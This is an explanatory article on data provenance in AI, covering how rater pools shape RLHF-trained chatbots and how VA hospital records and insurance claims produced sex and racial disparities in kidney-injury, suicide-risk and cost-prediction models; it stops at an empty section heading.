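# Institutional data provenance: whose lives and preferences AI systems learn from

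## How the source of data decides whom a model serves

Data provenance is the history of who produced a dataset, from whom, for what purpose and under what rules. It matters for artificial intelligence because most AI systems now in use are machine-learning models, which extract patterns from a large stock of examples instead of following rules written by their developers. Those examples usually come from organisations. A veterans' health service has decades of hospital records, an insurer has its claims, and a company that builds a chatbot pays people to mark which of two answers they prefer. Each organisation records the people it deals with in the form that suits its own work.

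Users cannot tell from a model's output whose records and judgments it is based on. A nurse who reads a risk score of 0.7 learns nothing from the number about the patients whose records were used to produce it, and someone who reads a chatbot's advice on a family quarrel cannot tell who rated earlier advice. These patients and raters are the system's hidden population when nobody tells users about them.

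Often somebody at an earlier stage knew whose data a model learned from. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) describe a provenance record as covering where data came from, where it went, in what context and through which processing steps. They observe that people mostly lose sight of data once it passes from one organisation to another. If a clinic licenses a model from a software firm that bought its records from a hospital group, the clinic may be unable to say whose records they were.

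### Four routes from an institution to a model

The source of data most obviously affects whom a model serves by determining who appears in the records. Training reduces a model's average error over the examples, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. A model that predicts kidney injury from American veterans' records, for instance, has learned almost entirely from men. Records can also underrepresent whole regions. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) cites a review of clinical AI studies with American patients in which 71% of the studies used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states supplied no patients. The amount of harm depends on whether the missing people differ from the others in ways that matter for the prediction, and sometimes they don't.

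An institution also decides which quantities to record, and a model can only learn to predict something that somebody recorded. Hospitals and insurers record what a patient's care costs, but they have no direct measure of how ill the patient is. A recorded quantity that stands in for the one developers want is called a proxy label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) describes a well-known case in which a model predicted health-care costs in place of illness, and Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Adding more patients to such a dataset would not fix the problem, because the model would still be predicting cost.

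An institution's practice patterns, meaning its habits of testing, treating and recording, also shape its data, independently of who its patients are. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined a year of records from two Boston hospitals, covering 669,452 patients. For each laboratory test, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted three-year survival. The timing was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests, probably because doctors order tests at odd hours or in quick succession when they are worried, so the timing reflects their judgment.

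That makes the timing useful inside the hospital but misleading outside it. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes how an early-warning system can rely on local habits of ordering and monitoring to score very well where its developers built it. In a hospital that runs the same tests on everyone at six in the morning, the signal would vanish even though the patients' bodies work the same way. Developers look for such failures through external validation, testing a model on data from an institution that did not supply its training data. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers can still learn something about the patients from such records if they model the hospital's habits explicitly.

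The last route is through people's judgments of a model's replies. No archive holds the correct reply to someone who asks how to turn down a wedding invitation, so chatbot developers collect opinions on candidate replies. People who judge or compare a model's outputs for training or testing are called raters. The company that pays for the ratings decides whom to hire and writes the instructions, as OpenAI did for its early assistant InstructGPT. The institution's influence on the model's behaviour is harder to see here than in a hospital dataset, and showing how strong it can be takes some arithmetic.

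### How ratings become behaviour

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a language model so that its outputs score higher on a second model, which developers have trained to imitate the raters. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides the procedure into four steps.

The first step is to collect preference data, which are records of which answer a rater marked as better when shown a prompt with two or more answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, points out that the winning answer need not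 be good, since it only has to beat the alternative on the screen. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training, so the strength of the preference makes no difference.

The developers then aggregate the verdicts. If several raters judged the same pair, the developers may keep only the majority's verdict or pool all the verdicts. In either case, the standard method discards which rater gave which verdict.

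In the third step the developers train a reward model on the pooled data. It assigns each answer a number, its reward, chosen so that the gaps between the numbers match how often raters preferred one answer to another. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B with rewards rA and rB,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

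When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-rewarded answer has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Only the gap matters, as Liu and colleagues note, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change these probabilities.

The last step is fine-tuning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this process would chase the score into strange territory where the reward model is unreliable, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution to this trade-off. For two answers it comes to

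fine-tuned odds of A over B = original odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

When β is small, the penalty is weak and the model follows the ratings closely. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model but is designed to reach the same solution, so the same arithmetic applies.

### The same opinions, two different models

Suppose two groups disagree about two answers, A and B. Group 1 prefers A 90% of the time, and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time. A company gets 80% of its ratings from group 1 and the rest from group 2. The pooled preference for A is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 76% into a reward gap of 1.15. If the model began at even odds between the answers and β is 0.5, fine-tuning raises the odds of A to exp(1.15/0.5), or roughly ten to one, so the model gives A about 91% of the time.

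If group 1 instead supplies 20% of the ratings, the pooled preference for answer A falls to 34%, the reward gap becomes −0.66, and the model gives answer A about 21% of the time. This happens only because the company hired raters from a different place, as no one's opinion has changed.

| Group 1's share of ratings | Pooled preference for A | Reward gap | Model gives A (β = 0.5) | Model gives A (β = 0.1) |
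|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 1.15 | 91% | 99.999% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 46% | 31% |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 | 21% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is closer to practice. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that fine-tuning raises the raters' pooled preference to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 this is the tenth power, and an 80% majority among raters becomes about 99.9999% of the model's output. Near the tipping point, a modest change in the mix of raters therefore has a large effect. At the same β, moving group 1's share from 40% to 50% raises the frequency of A from about a third of the model's answers to almost nine in ten.

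Majority voting at the aggregation step shifts the data in the same direction. If three raters drawn from the 76% pool judge each pair and the developers keep only the majority verdict, the preference for A rises to about 85% before the reward model is trained. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent developers do this. The survey treats the whole procedure as an election with an implicit voting rule. With many candidate answers and no prior majority vote, the fitted rewards rank each answer by how often a randomly drawn rater would prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This voting rule is the Borda count, which favours answers that few people object to over answers that please a narrower majority and annoy everyone else.

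This arithmetic assumes unlimited ratings and training that reaches its optimum. A real reward model has to generalise from a sparse set of comparisons to prompts that no rater saw, so the percentages are a reliable guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size in a particular chatbot.

### Is it wrong to average people?

One group prefers A 90% of the time and the other 20%, so the pooled figure of 76% describes neither. *PEBS* (2026) makes this point about rating scales, where the reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual person when developers drop the raters' identities. Halpern and colleagues trace the practice to an assumption that raters are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared truth.

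Treating disagreement among raters as error is sometimes right. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which nobody wants a model to repeat in half its answers. Slocum and colleagues object to amplifying majorities but concede that it can be useful when disagreement comes from carelessness. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. Siding firmly with the majority cleans the data if some raters are mistaken, but it suppresses the smaller group's preferences if raters want different things. A developer cannot tell which is happening from the preference data alone.

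Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested this by planting known biases in one set of preference data and measuring real raters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers in another. Models trained with DPO learned the shared bias in every setting tested. A correction removed most of it, but the developer must know which attribute to look for.

The ratings may not express preferences in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot, particularly on questions of value, and that small cues then decide what they say. When they removed the most inconsistent raters in their analysis of two datasets, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. So a company's quality checks, like its hiring, can change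 whom its model follows. The finding also complicates the two-group example, which assumes that each group has a settled view.

### What raters are for

Whether a lopsided pool of raters is a problem depends on what developers want from it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. These roles call for different procedures, but developers seldom separate them.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. The company should choose people who reproduce its decisions, test them against answers its staff have marked, and drop those who diverge too much. It may overrule a rater at any time. A simple majority vote is usually good enough, because the only target is the designers' judgment and disagreement is error. The pool of raters does not need to be representative. If the designers side with group 1 in the example above, they would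 do best to hire only from group 1.

Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers a fact the designers don't already know. The fact may be independent of anyone's opinion, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct. Expertise then matters most, and a majority verdict is defensible, since if each rater is right more often than wrong, the majority will tend to be right more often than any one of them. But the fact may also be what a community believes, such as whether it finds a word offensive. In that case the pool should mirror the community or consist of people who know its views well, and the developers should keep the percentages, because "76% of people find this acceptable" is a different finding from "acceptable".

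Under *authority*, raters decide on behalf of a public. Their verdict binds the designers because of who the raters are, even where the designers disagree and no correct answer exists. Coyne likens such a pool to a "mini-legislature" and sets two conditions for it. The raters must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the company must have agreed to give them this power. How to combine their votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the natural starting point, although a permanent minority may have a claim to extra weight. An unrepresentative pool is a serious fault in this role, because the raters' only claim to decide anything is that they represent the public. If the public in the example is split evenly between the groups, a pool with 80% from group 1 gives that group the decision.

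Coyne finds all three roles in published work and places OpenAI's early procedure under extension and Anthropic's under evidence. Some roles conflict when combined. For example, a company cannot consistently treat raters as the public's representatives and also remove them for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne worries most about companies that call their raters independent experts or the voice of the public while steering them towards the company's own view, because responsibility for the result then appears to shift partly to people who never controlled it.

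Coyne advises sorting the questions by kind and giving each kind its own raters. For example, Coyne would let a company set its chatbot's tone but have a representative public decide whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. That seems sensible, but someone must still decide how much each set of ratings counts when they conflict, and Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the same three-way choice again.

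### Representative and diverse

Calls for better raters or better patient data tend to use "representative" and "diverse" interchangeably. A representative group matches the proportions of a stated population, while a diverse one contains many kinds of people in any proportion. A panel with equal numbers from every religion in a country would be diverse but, in almost any country, unrepresentative. On Coyne's account, the authority role needs representative raters, and evidence about a community's views usually does too. Evidence about harm is different because people in unusual circumstances may be the only ones who can foresee how an answer would hurt them, and a representative pool might include only one or two of them.

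Dataset authors tend to favour diversity, though they use different terms for it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. They found that 66 appealed to broad coverage of different cases and 15 to the idea of a population in miniature. Ten claimed their data was representative without giving any grounds.

Whether a training sample mirrors the population or favours its less common members affects both overall accuracy and disparities between groups. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict income from American census data for California, using samples of 31,306 people. One sample matched the state's proportions by age, sex and race. Another favoured people with uncommon combinations of characteristics. The model trained on the proportional sample predicted Californians' incomes overall almost as well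 as one trained on five times as much data, while the error with the diverse sample was about 5% higher. But the diverse sample reduced by about a third one measure of the disparity in predictions between White people and Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data. A second measure, which accounts for people's actual incomes, also fell. A milder method of drawing a diverse sample lost less accuracy and removed less of the disparity.

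## Veterans' hospital records: kidney-injury and suicide-risk models

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system, with hospitals and clinics in every state. Its electronic records follow millions of veterans through years of care, which makes them unusually attractive for building medical models. Most of these patients are men. Two well-known models, one for kidney injury and one for suicide risk, were built from VA records, and critics have said that both serve women poorly.

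### DeepMind's kidney model

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that occurs in 10–20% of hospital admissions. Doctors usually recognise it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. By then the damage is often hard to reverse, so a warning a day or two earlier could help. *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues, 2019) described a neural network that Google's subsidiary DeepMind had built from the records of 703,782 VA patients to provide such a warning. Every six hours it estimated each patient's risk of kidney injury in the next 48 hours.

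Researchers commonly judge such models by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen moment shortly before an injury than to a randomly chosen moment that was not. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. DeepMind's network reached 92.1%, well above earlier models, and predicted 55.8% of injuries in advance, as Madami, Amaoge and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology*.

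About 94% of the patients were men. In DeepMind's own results, the model caught 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024) cites these figures as a reason to test the model on other patients. The small share of women in the data may explain the gap, although the dataset still included about 45,000 women.

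The model also relied on the VA's paperwork. One of its most informative inputs was the billing code for kidney cancer. Cao suggests this may be because the code often precedes surgery to remove the kidney. If so, the model was partly predicting operations the hospital already planned. The VA had not put the model into use when Cao wrote, and Madami and colleagues list no prospective trial of it.

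### Rebuilding the model in Michigan

DeepMind did not release its model, so anyone who wanted to test it elsewhere had to build a copy. Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan built one and published the results in 2022. They had to work inside the VA's computing system, which lacked the processors that large neural networks need, so they copied a simpler version that DeepMind had also reported, with an AUC of 88.9%.

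This version used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether a patient's creatinine has risen since admission, that ends in a prediction. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The Michigan team's copy had 160 trees and 1,467 inputs, none of them billing codes. DeepMind's had 3,599 inputs. The team drew on 278,813 VA hospitalisations from a single year at 118 hospitals, training the model on most of them and holding back a fifth for testing. They also tested it on 60% of 165,359 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women, and set the rest aside.

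For kidney injury of any severity, the copy had an AUC of 82.0% at the VA and 84.7% at Michigan, so overall it worked at least as well at Michigan. It was also as accurate for women as for men there. For severe injury, however, the model was clearly worse for women in both places. It also tended to overestimate women's risk. The team defined severe injury as creatinine above three times the patient's normal level, creatinine of at least 4.0 mg/dL, or a need for dialysis.

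If a shortage of women in the training data was the cause, adding women should have helped. The team continued training the finished model on a fifth of the Michigan hospitalisations, half of which were women's. The training procedure stopped after adding ten trees.

| Test patients and outcome | Original model, women / men | With ten added trees, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, any injury | 84.8% / 84.4% | 85.4% / 84.9% |
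| Michigan, severe injury | 76.3% / 82.7% | 85.5% / 88.6% |
| VA, any injury | 79.4% / 81.9% | 78.9% / 81.8% |
| VA, severe injury | 71.1% / 83.9% | 69.1% / 82.8% |

At Michigan, the gap between women and men for severe injury fell from 6.4 percentage points to 3.0. But much of the benefit from the added trees was unrelated to sex. For moderate and severe injuries combined, where moderate means that creatinine at least doubles, the added trees raised the AUC at Michigan from 65.5% to 81.8%, and women and men gained about equally. The original model had fit Michigan's patients poorly on that outcome.

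At the VA, the gap for severe injury grew from 12.8 points to 13.8, but this increase means little because the women's figure is probably based on only about 20 patients. Just 94 women in the whole VA dataset developed severe injury during their stay, and the test set held about a fifth of the women. The figure's published margin of error is about six points either way, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because each patient contributes several overlapping predictions. For dialysis alone, the gap at the VA narrowed slightly.

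The failure to close the gap is harder to dismiss. The Michigan training data contained more hospital stays by women than the VA training data (16,381 versus 10,083), but predictions for women at the VA did not improve. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, an account for general readers, Cao said the result had surprised the team "to some extent".

### Different women or different care?

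Women at the VA might differ medically from women at Michigan in ways that prevent lessons from one group from applying to the other. In their records, VA women were three years older on average, 59% were White compared with 81% at Michigan, and 6.5% had heart failure compared with 23%.

Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by assembling a group of Michigan women who resembled the VA women. They drew patients from the Michigan test set, favouring some over others and allowing repeats, until the group matched the VA women in average age and in the proportions who were White, had chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. They could not pair individual patients because security rules prevented them from analysing the two sets of records together.

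The extended model predicted severe injury about as well for Michigan women matched to resemble VA patients as for all Michigan women. Its AUC for the matched group was 85.6%, far above the 69.1% for women at the VA. If the women's characteristics had caused the poor performance at the VA, the model should have done badly on the matched group too.

The team concluded that the more likely cause was a difference in how VA doctors care for women and men. If, for example, VA doctors order creatinine tests later in an illness for women than for men, the same sequence of results would mean something different for each sex, and a model could not learn that difference from Michigan's records. This is a conjecture, since the team did not examine how VA doctors care for women.

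The matching also has weaknesses. It relied on four averages, which leave out a great deal, including anything particular to women who have served in the armed forces. The team also took patients' other conditions from the year before admission at the VA but from the current stay at Michigan, so part of the difference in heart failure may come from record-keeping. If so, the matched women were less alike than they seem.

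The number of women in the training data may still matter, since adding more women from other years of VA records might have narrowed the gap. The model could learn about women's kidneys from Michigan's women, but it could learn how the VA cares for women only from VA women. The experiment is evidence against the simpler remedy of balancing a dataset with women from anywhere.

Other evidence suggests that sites differ, though researchers disagree on why. In the test data, the original model's AUC for any injury ranged from 61.5% to 98.5% across individual VA hospitals. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, tested a kidney-injury model across six American health systems and concluded that accuracy was likely to fall when a model was moved between sites. They attributed this to risk factors that differ between populations,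 which is closer to the explanation the Michigan team rejected.

Cao and colleagues found no comparable gaps between racial groups. They suggest this may be because a fifth of the VA patients were Black, compared with 11% at Michigan.

### Kidney models with no sex gap

Later studies have found kidney models that work about equally well for both sexes. In *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*, Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024) used a Swiss dataset of 52,356 intensive-care admissions to train models on one sex only and test them on the other, a harsher test than the VA's 94% male dataset provides. One of their measures was the share of alarms that were correct. That share falls when a condition is rarer, even if the model distinguishes between patients equally well, so they corrected for how common kidney injury was in each sex. After the correction, both types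 of model they tried transferred well between the sexes.

This correction cannot explain the gap at the VA, because the AUC does not depend on how common a condition is. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lyu and colleagues predicted injury of any severity, and for that outcome the Michigan team had also found a small gap at the VA and none at Michigan. Doctors' habits also affect the data less in intensive care, where staff monitor every patient closely and measure urine output, which ordinary wards record inconsistently. A model can therefore rely less on when a doctor decided to order a test. If practice patterns caused the VA's gap, the gap should be smaller in intensive care.

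In *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026) test a model that predicts any acute kidney injury in intensive care. Its accuracy was similar for women and men, with AUCs of roughly 82–84%, when tested on later patients and on hospitals from another region. Its training data was nearly half female, so the results show that a model can work well for both sexes but provide little evidence about the effect of training on mostly male records.

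A small study of aortic surgery bears more directly on that question. *A Novel Predictive Model for Acute Kidney Injury Following Surgery* (2024) describes a model based partly on immune-system proteins in the blood. The sample had 118 men and 38 women, and the model did slightly better for women (AUC 96%) than for men (88%). With so few women, this is only weak evidence that a male majority can be harmless.

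### How the VA ranks patients by suicide risk

The VA uses its suicide-risk model, REACH VET, in everyday care. The developers trained it on suicide deaths, which the VA tracks through death certificates, so they did not need a proxy label such as health-care costs.

McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* describes how VA researchers built the model. They used records from 2009 to 2011 for every VA patient who died by suicide and, because suicide is rare, only 1% of those who survived each month. The first version used 381 variables. Patients in its top 0.1% for predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the rate of VA patients overall, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021). The researchers then cut the list to 61 variables with penalised regression, which keeps a variable only if it improves the predictions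 enough to outweigh a set penalty.

Since 2017 the VA has run the model every month and ranked the patients at each facility by score. When patients rank in the top 0.1% at their facility, a coordinator notifies their clinicians, who review the patients' care and try to contact them. Because patients are ranked only against others at the same facility, a score that puts a patient in the top 0.1% at one hospital may not do so at another.

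McCarthy reports that patients the programme flagged kept more appointments, started more safety plans and had fewer psychiatric admissions and documented suicide attempts. Neither the original evaluation nor a follow-up found a significant effect on deaths.

### Why the VA left out sexual trauma

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, investigated the model's 61 variables, and The Markup published its report as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*. Being divorced or widowed moved men up the ranking, but no comparable group of women got extra priority. Being a man, and especially a White man, raised the score. The model did not use military sexual trauma or violence by a partner, although both are linked to suicide among women veterans. The VA already asks every patient about sexual trauma during service, and about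 one in three women and one in 50 men report it.

The charity Disabled American Veterans had raised the omission in a report two months earlier. It also objected that the model used retired servicemen as its baseline, according to Government Executive (2024).

Matthew Miller, who directed the VA's suicide-prevention work, told the Fuller Project that the agency had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables. The agency left sexual trauma out because it was not among "the most powerful" predictors. Miller said that being male predicted suicide better than clinical factors known to affect women, and that divorce and bereavement predicted it only in men.

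The omission can harm women even if this explanation is accurate. The Markup reports that the VA has about 9 million patients, of whom just over 800,000 are women. If the reported rates of sexual trauma hold for all patients, about 270,000 women and 160,000 men have told the VA they experienced it, or roughly 5% of patients. A variable that applies to so few people can improve average accuracy across all patients only slightly, however informative it is about women. It may also overlap with variables already in the model, such as a diagnosis of depression, and penalised regression tends to drop overlapping variables. The choice of 61 variables therefore reflects how well they predict suicide among VA patients in general, most of whom are men.

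Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so a list of the patients most likely to die will include a larger share of the men than of the women. That is a reasonable case for giving men priority, but it does not justify a model that distinguishes levels of risk more finely among men than among women, because the women most at risk may then be hard to tell apart from other women. The suicide rate among women veterans rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, four times the increase among men. The VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on the women the model was flagging, so outsiders could not check how many there were.

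### The revised model

According to McCarthy, the VA began using a second version of its suicide-risk model in June 2025. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes it as based on the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. It has 650 predictors, more than ten times as many as the first version, covering patients' health, their demographics and the areas where they live. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version adds predictors such as military sexual trauma and partner violence, and drops race and ethnicity.

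Removing race ends the direct advantage for White veterans, but information about where people live may partly stand in for race. The revised model also adds sexual trauma, but it would treat patients who have not told VA staff about theirs as though they had experienced none. Anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three women veterans may have experienced sexual trauma, about twice the share who report it to the VA.

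Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes the new model's performance as equitable across demographic groups, but its summary does not give separate figures for women and men. "Equitable" could mean that flagged women and flagged men are equally likely to die by suicide, or that the model flags the same proportion of those who die by suicide in each sex. A single cut-off will rarely achieve both when suicide rates differ between the sexes, so the claim is hard to judge without separate figures.

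When a model serves a group poorly, retraining it on that group may help more than adding better variables. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (2025) examined patients involved in the criminal justice system, who have one of the highest suicide rates in VA care. Retraining the original model on these patients alone helped more than adding predictors specific to them. The gain was small, at about five more correctly flagged patients a month, and came from better prediction of suicide attempts, with no improvement for deaths. The researchers suggest trying the same approach for other high-risk patients. For women, that would mean a model that uses only variables shown to be useful among women.

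### Veterans missing from the list

A model that treated the sexes equally would still find few of the patients who die by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (2025) found that the original version missed 98.1% of suicide deaths among VA patients, and that only about five in every 10,000 flagged patients died by suicide. It missed so many deaths mainly because it flagged only one patient in 1,000, too few to include most deaths unless risk is extraordinarily concentrated. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped reduce the variables to 61, told Government Executive in *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that a different model for recently hospitalised patients would, with the same effort, find three times as many people who go on to die by suicide.

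The records may also understate women's needs. In a survey of veterans who served after the September 2001 attacks, women reported substantially more mental-health and substance-use problems than men but had no increase in mental-health appointments (Schoenherr, 2026, *Mental health care may not keep pace with needs of women veterans*). REACH VET draws on diagnoses, prescriptions and emergency visits, which all depend on a patient seeing a clinician, so the record of a woman who cannot get an appointment may show few signs of risk.

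The model does not cover most veterans who die by suicide, because they do not use VA health care. Of the 6,392 who died in 2021, only 38% had been using it. Slayton's *Suicide rate among military veterans sees little change, VA data shows* (2026) reports 6,488 deaths in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before. FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that the suicide rate fell among veterans enrolled in VA health care and rose among those who were not.

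## Insurers' records: predicting cost and length of stay

An insurance claim is a request for payment that lists the patient's diagnosis, the treatment, the date and the price, because an insurer needs those facts to settle the bill. Claims cover millions of people and cost little to reuse, so companies and researchers have long used them to predict who will need expensive care. *Validation of a method for identifying nursing home admissions using administrative claims* says that claims are most accurate and complete on matters related to payment, but lack information on important risk factors such as smoking and family history.

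Claims also leave out untreated illness. A claim exists only if a patient sought care, a clinician provided it and someone sent a bill. In an insurer's files, a man with undiagnosed diabetes looks the same as a man without diabetes. Hospital records also miss untreated illness, as the VA's do for women who can't get appointments, but they contain test results. A claim for a blood test usually shows that a laboratory ran it and what it charged, but not the result.

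### Ranking patients by future cost

American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial software to choose patients. The industry estimates that software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine it, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues worked with a large academic hospital to obtain one product's inputs and scores, along with the patients' medical records.

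The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, all insured primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a patient's claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

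To test for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether patients with the same score were equally ill whatever their race. If R is the score and Y is the outcome it ought to track, the score is unbiased when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where E stands for the average. Everything depends on the choice of Y. When they used illness, the score failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The difference in blood sugar alone was large enough to imply a 30% difference in mortality.

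Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs the next year. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. The developers had trained the model to predict cost, and it did so about equally well for both groups.

To measure how many places Black patients had lost, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

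### How an accurate model ranks a sicker patient lower

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices may all contribute. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more preventive care.

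A comparison of average costs would have hidden this. Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. Someone looking only at those averages might have concluded that Black patients were getting plenty of care.

An invented example with three patients shows how this happens. Suppose the health system spends $3,000 a year on each of patient A's conditions but only $2,000 on each of B's and C's, perhaps because B and C live far from a clinic. Suppose also that the model predicts everyone's cost perfectly.

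| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Actual cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| B | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| C | 6 | $2,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

Patient B is sicker than A but ranks lower, and C has two more conditions than A but gets the same score. The scores don't rank the patients by how sick they are, even though every cost prediction is correct. The fault lies in choosing cost, a proxy label for illness, as the target. A more powerful learning method couldn't improve on these predictions, and hiding the patients' race wouldn't help because the table doesn't include it.

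The study's own measure of illness has a weaker version of the same problem. It counts chronic conditions from diagnoses, which patients get only by seeing a clinician. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

### Changing the target

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. Care-management programmes are partly meant to save money, and the patients who will cost most might seem to have the most to gain. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable and say that most of the industry made it, as did non-profit hospitals and academic groups. But they point out that the programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and that spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

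The researchers then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would need attention that year. The table shows what the 3% of patients ranked highest by each model accounted for in the remaining third of the data.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
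|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. It also made the selection only slightly worse by the programme's own standards. The patients whom the third model selected accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model. The second model would have been best for preventing hospital stays, and it also selected more Black patients than the total-cost model.

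None of these models came near the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which a model has to predict, and every swap replaced a White patient with a Black one. Its result measures the size of the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better target would achieve.

Doctors could overrule the ranking, but the score still largely determined who got help, and doctors' judgment corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

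The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, using the same patients and inputs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they planned to develop the new target further and include it in a later version of the product.

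The developers removed most of the disparity without adding patients or using data from other institutions, because the records already contained a better measure of need than the one they had been using. In the kidney study, by contrast, adding women from another hospital system did not help the women at the VA.

### nH Predict and its six million patients

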